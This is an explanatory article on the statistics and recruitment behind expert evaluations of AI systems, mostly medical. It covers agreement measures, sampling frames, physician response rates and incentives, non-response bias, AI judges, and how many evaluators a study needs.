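# Representative samples, convenience samples and AI judges in the expert evaluation of AI systems

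## What an expert evaluation of an AI system estimates

In an expert evaluation of an AI system, people with professional training read the system's answers to questions in their field and rate them against written criteria. Researchers use this method where no answer key exists. For example, a paragraph of medical advice can be accurate, incomplete and dangerous at the same time, so someone has to read it to judge it. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 medical studies of this kind and grouped the qualities being rated into 17 dimensions, including accuracy, completeness, empathy, bias and harm. Evaluators scored most of these on a Likert scale, a short set of ordered options such as "disagree" to "agree".

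One case from *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes into the final score. A patient using a health app asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether taking it during pregnancy would affect the baby. The study put this and 99 other patient questions to two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both since superseded. Both models answered that Accutane is not an antibiotic, that it causes severe birth defects, and that patients must use two forms of birth control and take regular pregnancy tests. Llama's answer also told a patient who becomes pregnant to stop the drug at once, and mentioned that a doctor may discuss ending the pregnancy. Physicians rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer fits current medical knowledge, addresses the question and communicates the risks.

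One physician could mark GPT-4 down for leaving out what to do after a positive test, while another could find its warning sufficient and think Llama's remark about ending the pregnancy out of place. Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians through a freelance platform, and three of them rated each answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the physicians' agreement on whole answers was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but only 0.24 for communicating risks. The results also depended on whether they rated whole answers or individual sentences. Answers written by physicians, which the study also included, came last on correctness when rated whole (0.78 out of 1, against 0.92 and 0.93 for the models), but first when rated sentence by sentence, at 0.99.

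On other forms, experts mark which answer they prefer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians saw two answers without the systems' names and compared them on five criteria, from "A much better" to "B much better". The result is a win rate instead of an average score, but it depends just as much as an average score does on which questions and physicians the researchers used.

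### The target quantity

Write *Y*ₛ(*q*, *r*) for the rating that evaluator *r* gives to system *s*'s answer to question *q*. Let *Q* be the whole population of questions that matter, for example everything patients ask about acne drugs, and let *R* be the target population of specialists, for example all practising dermatologists in a country. The quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate is the average over both:

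$$\theta_s = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|R|}\sum_{q \in Q}\,\sum_{r \in R} Y_s(q,r)$$

Nobody can compute θ directly, since every dermatologist would have to rate an answer to every question. A study instead estimates θ by averaging some evaluators' ratings of answers to some of the questions.

The gap between sample and population is well known in the case of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error, and two systems may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Few test-makers choose their questions in a way that supports claims about the wider universe. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks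 in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 17.1% used any random sampling of test items, while 12.3% took all their items from whatever was readily accessible.

The same logic applies to evaluators. An average over six freelance physicians is a plain fact about those six and an uncertain estimate for physicians at large. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that dates from the 1970s, splits this uncertainty into parts. Suppose every evaluator rates every system on every question. The variance of the error in comparing systems is then, leaving out the noise from repeated runs,

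$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{sq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sqr}}{n_q n_r}$$

where *n*_q is the number of questions and *n*_r the number of evaluators. The first term is there because systems do better on some questions than on others, the second because some evaluators favour some systems, and the third because an evaluator may favour a system only on particular questions. An evaluator who is strict with everyone adds nothing, because strictness lowers all the systems alike.

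The middle term does not contain the number of questions, so adding questions never shrinks it. Anand (2026) measured the effect in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using nine AI models to evaluate 42 systems. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions, real differences between systems could account for at most 0.60 of the variance in scores with one evaluator, even with unlimited questions. Leaving out three evaluators that few people would choose in practice raised this limit to 0.80. In a smaller trial, asking which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised it to 0.99. These limits are specific to those models and that test, but the algebra is the same for human evaluators.

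*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded health conversations. Each judgment recorded whether an answer met a criterion. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. So hardly any physician was consistently harsh or lenient, but the physicians still split in 22.5% of cases, disagreeing over particular answers. They split more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%).

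The 2.4% comes from comparing physicians within one recruited group, so it does not show how much the results would change if a study recruited different physicians. If the whole group preferred cautious advice, for example, that preference would not appear as a difference between its members.

Researchers have three ways to approximate the average over specialists:

- **A probability sample.** They draw evaluators from a sampling frame, such as a professional register, so that everyone on the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Weighting each rating by the inverse of that chance gives an average that is right in expectation, provided that the list is complete and the people they invite take part.
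- **A convenience sample.** They ask colleagues, volunteers or freelancers. Nobody knows what chance each specialist had of ending up in the panel, so no weighting can be derived from the design.
- **An AI judge.** A language model grades the answers in place of a person, which replaces the average over *R* with the output of a program.

Making a convenience sample larger does not correct its bias. Suppose that 30% of dermatologists work in teaching hospitals and would rate an answer 3.2 out of 5 on average, while the other 70% would rate it 4.0. The population average is 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.76. If a panel is drawn only from teaching hospitals, increasing it from five members to 500 would tend to bring its average closer to 3.2, not to 3.76.

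An AI judge has no panel members who could be unrepresentative, but its output depends on the wording of the instructions, the model and the number of runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) treats these as separate sources of error, to be measured like differences between people. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters of student essays differed less than human raters in average strictness but more in how they ranked particular students against each other. With two essays and two raters per student, the reliability of the scores was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) keeps human ratings as the quantity of interest and uses AI ratings as auxiliary measurements. This fits the formula above, in which θ is an average over specialists even when an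 AI does the grading.

### Reliability, generalisation and construct validity

A score is reliable if repeating the procedure would give the same score. It generalises if it would hold for the target population of specialists and questions. It has construct validity if the rating measures what matters, which in medicine is usually safe and effective care. Usage varies. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in counting generalisability as one of six aspects of construct validity. Separating the terms is useful because each problem has a different remedy. More ratings can improve reliability, but a biased panel needs different people, and a rating that doesn't measure what matters needs to be replaced with a different measurement.

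A trial in Kano, Nigeria, shows how a fairly consistent result can fail on the other two counts. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and then rated both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 of the patients, two academic physicians per patient also rated the plans from the written notes.

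The academics preferred the plans that the workers had revised with AI. By their ratings, AI feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points and the share that risked long-term harm by 8.4 points. Analysing each academic's ratings separately gave very similar results, which is evidence of reliability, though nobody repeated the exercise. The academics' verdict did not carry over to another group of qualified doctors, the physicians who had treated the same 59 patients. Their ratings showed reductions of 3.6 and 6.5 points, neither statistically significant.

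Laboratory tests did not show better care either. The researchers tested patients for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The AI feedback did not help the workers order tests for the patients who turned out to have these conditions, and it did not make those patients' treatment more appropriate. These results do not settle who was right, because the academics' preference seems to have come largely from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the tests do not cover. Abaluck and colleagues allow that the academics may have known more about long-term risk. The researchers had also picked the 59 patients because the treating physicians' harm ratings were high or had changed sharply. The trial does show that a favourable rating of the written notes was poor evidence of better treatment for the conditions the researchers tested for.

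An AI system's answers can be much better than the outcomes they lead to. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, re-examined an experiment in which language models named the right condition in 95% of cases when given a complete written description. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%. They estimate that about half of the drop came from how people phrased their questions and carried on the conversation, which a more realistic test could capture. The rest came from what people did with the answers, which can't be measured by rating the answers alone.

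AI judges are a clearer example of reliability without validity. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdicts on every repeat run. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), two of the models examined scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeat runs while strongly favouring answers in one position.

### Measures of agreement

Most studies report reliability as agreement between evaluators. Suppose evaluators A and B each rate the same 20 answers as poor, fair or good:

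| | B: poor | B: fair | B: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: poor** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **A: fair** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **A: good** | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on the diagonal, which is (4 + 3 + 9) / 20 = 80%. It doesn't correct for chance, although two people rating at random would sometimes agree, and it counts a disagreement between fair and good the same as one between poor and good.

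Weighted kappa deals with both problems. It counts each disagreement by its size, here 1 for neighbouring categories and 2 for poor against good. The four disagreements in the table are all between neighbours, so the observed total is 4. If A and B kept their row and column totals but rated independently, they would be expected to differ by one step on 7.5 answers and by two steps on 5, giving an expected total of 7.5 + 2 × 5 = 17.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4/17.5 = 0.77. Many studies square the distances, so that poor against good counts 4, which gives 0.85 on this table. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study states its weights.

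Now suppose that the system is better and nearly every answer is good. A rates 19 answers good and one fair. B does the same but picks a different answer as the fair one. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 1.9 disagreements and they have 2, so kappa falls to 1 − 2/1.9 = −0.05 even though agreement has risen. This happens regularly in real studies. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which evaluators rated AI summaries of legal reasoning, one criterion had a kappa of −0.11 although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. A kappa like that does not show that the evaluators were careless, because a set with almost no bad answers gives little chance to see whether they could recognise one.

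Some versions of kappa avoid the collapse by defining chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used, assumes that a random evaluator picks each category equally often. On the 19-to-1 ratings it gives 0.85, while the ordinary version gives −0.05, so values from different versions of kappa are not comparable.

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of evaluators, missing data and several types of scale. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025), alpha for the completeness of medical answers was 0.37 among human evaluators and 0.81 among three AI judges. The AI judges could agree this closely and still all be making the same mistake.

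Measured agreement depends as much on what the evaluators are compared with as on the formula. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases and the majority of experts in 51%.

Kendall's tau depends only on the order in which two evaluators rank the answers. It is the number of pairs of answers that both evaluators put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (versions for tied scores adjust the divisor). Suppose A gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and B gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. All six pairs are in the same order, so tau is 1, its maximum. But percentage agreement is zero, and weighted kappa is 0.33 with plain distances and 0.71 with squared ones.

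Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two systems can use an evaluator who scores everything a point low, as long as that evaluator rates both. But if a hospital accepts only answers rated 4 or higher, low scoring changes how many it accepts, because A would pass two of the four answers and B only one.

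## Recruiting a representative sample of specialists

To draw a probability sample of specialists, researchers first have to define the target population. "Cardiologist" could mean anyone licensed in cardiology, anyone who treated a heart patient in the past year, or anyone on a hospital's cardiology staff, and these groups may rate an AI system differently. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) included only pathologists who had interpreted breast specimens for at least a year and planned to continue for another year. *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks* (Wiant, Geisen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed only oncologists who had treated cancer patients in the previous 12 months. Rules like these exclude people who hold a licence but no longer do the work. But researchers usually have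 to ask each person whether they meet the criteria, so they never learn whether the people they fail to reach would have qualified.

### The sampling frame

Next, researchers need a list of the population, ideally a national register of everyone with a licence. For *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making*, researchers in Sweden contacted 700 licensed members of each of five professions, including physicians, nurses and dentists. Of the 1,627 people who replied, only 26 had a different profession from the one listed.

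Researchers in the United States often buy a list instead, and these lists vary in quality. For *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*, Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024) obtained 22,085 email addresses of supposed neurologists from a medical marketing company. They removed 332 duplicates and emailed the rest. Of the 879 people who completed the survey, 29% were not neurologists, partly because the list included related professionals such as neurosurgeons.

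The choice of list also affects how many people reply. For *Current practice patterns and gaps in guideline-concordant breast cancer survivorship care*, researchers first wrote to 1,500 oncologists from a commercial database; 172 replied, and 54 were eligible. They then wrote to 899 from the pool of ASCO, the American oncologists' society; 257 replied, and 190 were eligible. But a society's list leaves out specialists who never joined, so reminders cannot reach them.

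Some populations have no usable list of members, so a survey of them produces a convenience sample however widely the invitation is sent. *Exploring educational needs on frailty outside geriatrics* surveyed specialists across Europe through the European Union of Medical Specialists, an umbrella body that sent out the questionnaire centrally. The researchers could not determine how many people received it or describe those who did not answer, so they estimated each specialty's response rate by dividing the number of replies by the size of the corresponding specialist body.

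### Strata, random draws and licence checks

A simple random draw from a register can miss small specialties or thinly populated regions. Researchers therefore divide the list into strata, such as cardiologists in the north, and draw names at random within each. If they draw in proportion to each stratum's size, a small specialty may still contribute only one or two people. The Swedish researchers took 700 people from each profession. This makes the professions easy to compare, but the results must be weighted to describe the health workforce as a whole.

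Researchers evaluating an AI system can also invite specialists in proportion to the number of questions in each specialty. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, each specialty's share of the invited physicians matched its share of the questions to within about 0.2 percentage points. This suits a study in which each physician rates questions from their own field, but the resulting average describes that mix of questions, not the medical profession.

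Stratifying doesn't help when a specialty has few members. If a country has 400 specialists in a field, researchers will probably invite all of them, and the panel's makeup then depends entirely on who agrees to take part. Researchers can merge the field with a related one to reach a target number, but most of the ratings may then come from the larger field.

Researchers can check specialists' licences and eligibility before or after inviting them. Wiant and colleagues had interviewers telephone each sampled oncologist's office first, which takes staff time but avoids sending questionnaires to the wrong people. Hawa and colleagues relied on respondents' own survey answers. This takes less staff time, but the number of replies then overstates the number of usable ones.

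### Response rates, reminders and payment

Most invited physicians do not take part, and participation has been falling. *Incentive and Reminder Strategies to Improve Response Rate for Internet-Based Physician Surveys* (Cook, Wittich and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis that found an average response rate of 53% in surveys of health professionals, and a review in which rates below 20% were not uncommon for online surveys of physicians. The paper's own survey took about seven minutes and concerned rules that affect nearly every American doctor. Of 4,648 email addresses, 682 were undeliverable, and 11.4% of the remaining physicians answered at least one question.

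The newest figures are no better. In *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026) drew 280 emergency physicians from the Masterfile, the American Medical Association's database of doctors. They offered $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire and sent six emails over about five months, but only 20 physicians completed it.

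| Invited group | Source of names | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians (*Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making*) | Licensed members of the profession | 44% |
| US oncologists (Wiant and colleagues) | Masterfile | 29% |
| US oncologists (*Current practice patterns and gaps in guideline-concordant breast cancer survivorship care*) | Professional society | 29% |
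| US oncologists (same survey) | Commercial database | 11% |
| US physicians (Cook and colleagues) | Commercial database | 11% |
| US emergency physicians, emails only (Marcus and colleagues) | Masterfile | 7% |
| US neurologists and related professionals (Hawa and colleagues) | Marketing list | 4% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. For example, Cook and colleagues counted anyone who answered at least one question, while Hawa and colleagues counted only completed surveys.

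*Methodologies for Improving Response Rates in Surveys of Physicians* (2007), a systematic review of 66 reports, concluded that even small payments raise response rates, that token gifts are much less effective, and that post and telephone generally work better than fax or the web. In *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research*, a later review, payment raised response rates in nine of 11 studies, and paper did better than other formats in seven of eight. Cook and colleagues' offer of a free book worth about $10 made no clear difference, which fits the earlier finding on token gifts.

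Paying more raises response less than one might expect. According to earlier research cited in *Does an offer for a free on-line continuing medical education (CME) activity*, response hardly changes between $1 and $20, although in one trial 68% of physicians responded with a $50 cheque, compared with 52% with $20. Hawa and colleagues randomly assigned email recipients to offers ranging from nothing to $75. Completion rose from 1.1% with no payment to 1.8% at $10 and 2.9% at $75, which still left out 97% of the people invited.

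Paying before the work is done has a larger effect. Wiant and colleagues sent some oncologists a $50 cheque with the questionnaire and promised others the same cheque on completion. Of those eligible, 41% cooperated when paid in advance and 29% when promised payment afterwards. Only 6% of those who never responded cashed the cheque. Paying in advance was 30% cheaper overall because people replied sooner and needed fewer reminders.

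Marcus and colleagues tried this on the physicians who had ignored their emails. They posted a personal letter to 200 of them, all of whom could still earn the $200. With the letter alone, 8.8% completed the survey. When the envelope also contained a $2 bill, 35.6% did. With an empty debit card, to be loaded with the $200 on completion, 23.3% did, and with both the card and the bill, 29.1% did. Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences between the three enclosures could be due to chance, but all three clearly did better than the letter alone. In total, 67 of the original 280 physicians (24%) completed the survey after the emails and letters.

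Cook and colleagues received more replies after each of six reminder emails, whereas a single paper reminder had no clear effect. Mass email is the cheapest method, but it also makes it hardest to pay specialists in advance. Marcus and colleagues had to drop 60 physicians whose home addresses they could not verify, and Hawa and colleagues judged prepayment too expensive for a list as long as theirs.

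Researchers can also recruit a standing network of physicians once and survey it repeatedly, as Brtnikova, Crane and colleagues (2018) did in *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys*. Physicians in their network answered 13 surveys without payment. But a high response rate within such a network leaves out the physicians who declined to join it.

### How Elmore and colleagues recruited pathologists

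Elmore and colleagues studied how often practising pathologists agree with leading experts about breast biopsies. Their study did not involve AI, but as in an expert evaluation, many specialists independently judged the same material. They identified 691 pathologists in eight US states from public information and approached them first by email, then through two more emails, post and telephone.

Of the 691, 146 were ineligible. The team could not reach another 156 or confirm that they were eligible. That left 389, of whom 137 declined and 252 agreed. Elmore and colleagues report a participation rate of 65%, which is 252 out of 389 and leaves out the 156. If they are included, the rate is 252 out of 545, or 46%.

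The team assigned half of the 252 pathologists to this study and the other half to a related one on digital images. Each pathologist in the first group received 60 glass slides, and 115 of the 126 finished all of them, most in 15 to 17 hours. They received no money, only free credits towards their required continuing education and a comparison of their diagnoses with those of the experts and their peers. Elmore and colleagues think that many took part because they wanted to improve at a difficult task. People who rate an AI system's answers have no obvious equivalent incentive, although researchers could show them how their colleagues rated the same answers.

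Three internationally known breast pathologists supplied the reference diagnoses. They first judged all 240 slides in the collection separately, agreeing unanimously on 75%, and settled the rest in discussion. The 115 participants matched the resulting consensus in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses. The rate depended heavily on what the slide showed:

| Consensus diagnosis | Participants who agreed |
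|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% |

For slides with atypia, 35% of the diagnoses were less serious than the experts' consensus and 17% were more serious. Elmore and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the experts' classifications predict patients' outcomes better, so a diagnosis that differs from the consensus isn't necessarily wrong.

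A study that recruited only at teaching hospitals would probably have overstated how well ordinary pathologists agree with experts. Pathologists with a primary post at an academic medical centre matched the consensus 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched it 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Both differences are modest. Only 11 of the 115 participants held a primary academic post. The sample was less balanced geographically, since 49 of the 115 worked in Washington state.

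### The Brazilian primary-care panel

Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, recruited evaluators for an AI system that writes plain-language instructions on how to take a prescribed medicine. The system is for use in the electronic health record of Brazil's public primary-care clinics. The evaluators had to work in the public health system and be legally authorized to prescribe, a group that in these clinics includes physicians, dentists and nurses.

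The team sent 1,111 email invitations across the country with the help of municipal health managers. It hoped for at least 60 volunteers and did not attempt a probability sample. The 134 people who consented were trained through written and video explanations and online meetings. Of these, 72 completed no evaluations, which left an unpaid panel of 62, equal to 5.6% of the number of invitations.

Each evaluator wrote prescriptions for at least three imaginary patients and then rated the instructions generated by one of three AI models, without knowing which model it was. The 16 patient scenarios and three models made 48 combinations. The panel produced 198 ratings, an average of about four per combination, but they were spread unevenly. One physician scenario received 28 ratings and another only three. Two combinations had no ratings and eight had just one, which Reis and colleagues attribute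 to the difficulty of enrolling people combined with random assignment.

Reis and colleagues justify the panel's size by saturation, the idea from qualitative research that a study has enough participants once they have revealed all the main kinds of problem. This is a reasonable way to find out which mistakes the models make, but much weaker support for estimating how common they are. The evaluators judged that 22.7% of GPT-4's instructions could lead a patient to take a medicine incorrectly, but that figure comes from 66 ratings by volunteers, and prescribers who ignored the email might have been stricter or more lenient.

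### How many invitations a full panel needs

The 2026 evaluation of clinical AI tools invited 12,000 US physicians, of whom 149 finished, or 1.24%. Spread over 30 specialties, that is about five people in each. Suppose a study wants 30 in each:

$$\frac{30 \times 30}{149/12{,}000} \approx 72{,}500 \text{ invitations}$$

This comes to about 2,400 invitations per specialty, so a specialty with fewer members could not be expected to supply 30 evaluators even if the researchers invited everyone. Sending 72,500 invitations would yield 30 evaluators per specialty only on average. The number who finish varies by chance, so about half of the specialties would fall short. To give each specialty roughly a 95% chance of reaching 30, researchers would have to plan for an average of 40, which takes nearly 97,000 invitations.

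The completion rate matters far more than any other number in this calculation. At the Brazilian panel's rate of 5.6%, researchers would need to send about 16,100 invitations to get the same 900 evaluators. They would need only 2,700 if they could match the study by Elmore and colleagues, in which about a third of the listed pathologists agreed to take part and would have finished at the observed rate.

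### Why a random draw is not enough

Even when specialists are invited at random, those who take part may not be representative. Suppose that 10% of a specialty's members are enthusiastic about AI and would rate a system 4.5 out of 5 on average, while the other 90% would rate it 3.5. If 4% of the invited enthusiasts finish the evaluation but only 0.9% of the other invitees do, about a third of the panel will be enthusiasts. The panel's average rating will then be 3.83, compared with 3.6 for the whole specialty.

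Write ρ for a specialist's chance of finishing if invited, and *Y* for the rating that the specialist would give. The bias of an unweighted average is then approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho, Y)}{\bar{\rho}}$$

where the numerator is the covariance between the two, meaning how far they rise and fall together, and the denominator is the average completion rate. The number of invitations does not appear, so sending more of them leaves the bias in place, just as enlarging a convenience sample does. The low completion rate is what makes the bias large: if half of all specialists finished and the two groups still differed by 3.1 percentage points, the bias would be less than 0.01.

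Hendrix, Maisel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of response bias in three surveys on primary care providers' experiences*, had a rare chance to study the effects of non-response, because three US surveys had asked primary-care physicians similar questions about electronic health records. One had a response rate of 100% because family doctors had to complete it to keep their certification. The second, a federal survey, had a rate of 18.2%. For the third, the University of California, San Francisco, emailed a random sample of 90,000 physicians eight times and received replies from 3.6%.

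| | Required (100%) | Federal (18.2%) | University (3.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 to 44 | 42.1% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| In academic practice | 8.4% | 6.4% | 29.2% |
| Very satisfied with their record system | 26.7% | 29.1% | 19.4% |
| Often have information from outside care | 22.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% |
| Over four hours of paperwork after work | 17.1% | 8.4% | 12.2% |

The university's respondents were less satisfied than those in the required survey, and Hendrix and colleagues suspect that people with complaints were more willing to answer. The federal survey's results on information from outside care were close to the required survey's, but only half as many doctors reported heavy after-hours paperwork, perhaps because doctors with that workload had no time for a voluntary survey. So a response rate alone does not show which answers are biased, or in which direction.

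When Hendrix and colleagues compared doctors of similar age, type of practice or record system, the surveys still differed, so adjusting for such traits would not have removed the differences. Some of the gap may instead be due to coverage, since the required survey included only family doctors and the others included all of primary care.

It may matter less which physicians respond, because earlier research cited in *The impact of survey mode on the response rate* suggests that they have fairly similar knowledge and attitudes. Consistent with this, Wiant and colleagues found that paying in advance raised cooperation by 12 percentage points without significantly changing the answers. But their survey reached far more than 1.2% of its population, and doctors' opinions about AI could easily affect both their willingness to evaluate it and the ratings they give.

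### Checks that remain

Researchers can start by comparing the people who finished with everyone on the list. Elmore and colleagues bought data on all the pathologists they had invited and found no significant differences in age, sex, amount of patient care or size of the local population between those who took part and those who did not. That is reassuring, but the two groups could still have differed in diagnostic skill, which none of these traits measures.

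Comparing averages can also hide differences between respondents and invitees. In Cook and colleagues' survey, the mean age was 55.3 for respondents and 54.9 for invitees, because younger and older physicians were both under-represented and the two gaps cancelled out. Only 8.8% of physicians under 45 and 9.0% of those 65 or older responded, compared with 14.9% of those aged 55 to 64.

The R-indicator summarises such comparisons in one number. It is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the estimated response probabilities, so it equals 1 when everyone is equally likely to respond. Wiant and colleagues obtained 0.92 and 0.93 for their two payment groups. The measure stops being useful at very low response rates. If half of a profession has a 0.6% chance of responding and the other half has a 1.8% chance, the R-indicator is 0.99, even though the second half is three times as likely to end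 up in the panel.

A better check is to get ratings from people who did not respond at first. Researchers could draw 200 of them at random and mail each a few of the AI system's answers to rate, with cash enclosed. If the 36% response rate from Marcus and colleagues held for this task, about 70 would reply, and their ratings could be compared with those of the original panel. A clear difference would be strong evidence of non-response bias, but similar ratings would be weaker evidence against it, because about 130 people would still not have answered.

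## How many specialists are needed and what they cost

Researchers have to decide how many specialists to recruit and how many answers each should rate. Six specialists who rate 500 answers each and 150 who rate 20 each both produce 3,000 ratings. At a fixed fee per rating, the two panels cost the same in fees, but their average scores are not equally precise.

### The variance of an average score

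Suppose that a study rates one AI system, and that both its questions and its evaluators are random samples. Each rating can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$Y(q,r) = \mu + a_q + b_r + e_{qr}$$

Here μ is the average over all questions and all specialists, *a* is how much better or worse than usual the system does on question *q*, and *b* is how lenient or strict evaluator *r* is. The residual *e* is whatever remains, such as an evaluator's dislike of a particular answer.

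If every question receives the same number of ratings and every evaluator gives the same number, the study's average score equals μ plus the average of the *a*s, the average of the *b*s and the average of the *e*s. These three averages vary independently, so their variances add up. The average of *n* independent draws has the variance of one draw divided by *n*. With *n*_q questions, *n*_r evaluators and *N* ratings in total, this gives

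$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

Unlike in a comparison of two systems, an evaluator's general strictness does not cancel out here.

As an example, consider a five-point scale with standard deviations of 0.6 for questions, 0.4 for evaluators and 0.7 for the residual. With 500 questions and 3,000 ratings, the question term is 0.36/500 = 0.00072 and the residual term is 0.49/3,000 = 0.00016. With six evaluators, the evaluator term is 0.16/6 = 0.0267, which is 97% of the total. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.166, so the 95% interval is ±0.33 (1.96 × 0.166). With 150 evaluators, the evaluator term falls to 0.0011 and the interval narrows to ±0.09.

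| Evaluators | Ratings by each | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | ±0.33 |
| 15 | 200 | ±0.21 |
| 30 | 100 | ±0.15 |
| 60 | 50 | ±0.12 |
| 150 | 20 | ±0.09 |
| 600 | 5 | ±0.07 |

With six evaluators, the interval would still be ±0.32 even if they rated an unlimited number of questions. The real interval is somewhat wider, because the multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the researchers already know how much specialists differ. If they estimate this from the same six people, the multiplier is about 2.57 and the interval is ±0.43.

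A common mistake is to treat all 3,000 ratings as independent. The total variance of a single rating is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.49 = 1.01, and dividing it by 3,000 gives an interval of ±0.04, about a ninth of the correct width for six evaluators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that results from real ratings became less significant, and studies needed larger budgets, once the analysis allowed for differences between raters. Such an analysis requires a record of which evaluator gave each rating, which public benchmarks often omit.

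A large panel helps more when evaluators differ more. In the example, differences between evaluators account for 16% of the variance in single ratings, compared with 2.4% in the yes-or-no verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. If the share in the example were also 2.4%, six evaluators would give an interval of ±0.13 and 150 would give ±0.06. A rubric that leaves less room for personal strictness can therefore reduce the number of evaluators needed.

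A few evaluators can also be enough when the aim is only to rank. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, one human rater reached the target reliability if each student wrote at least four essays of each type.

### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists ("readers") interpret images from many patients, usually once with each of two methods, such as with and without AI assistance. The analysis treats both the readers and the patients as random samples.

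*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) works through an example in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random one without. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

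Hillis and Schartz used these data to plan a larger study with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. Five radiologists would need to read 213 cases for a conclusion about radiologists and patients in general, but only 126 for a conclusion limited to those five radiologists. With eight radiologists, 134 cases would be enough for the general conclusion, but with three, even 2,000 would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study that generalises to other readers. With fewer, they advise researchers to limit the conclusion to the readers who took part.

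A study needs fewer radiologists and fewer readings if every radiologist uses both methods. Eight radiologists who did so would make 2,144 readings in total. If each radiologist used only one method, the study would need 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings for the same chance of detecting the difference. An evaluation that compares two AI systems can save ratings in the same way, by giving each specialist both systems' answers to the same questions.

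The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). It recommends a multi-reader multi-case study with readers who represent the intended users, and asks manufacturers to justify the number of readers on both statistical and clinical grounds. The FDA also recommends confidence intervals that allow for differences between readers, training on cases that do not appear in the test, and a gap of at least four weeks between sessions in which a reader sees the same case.

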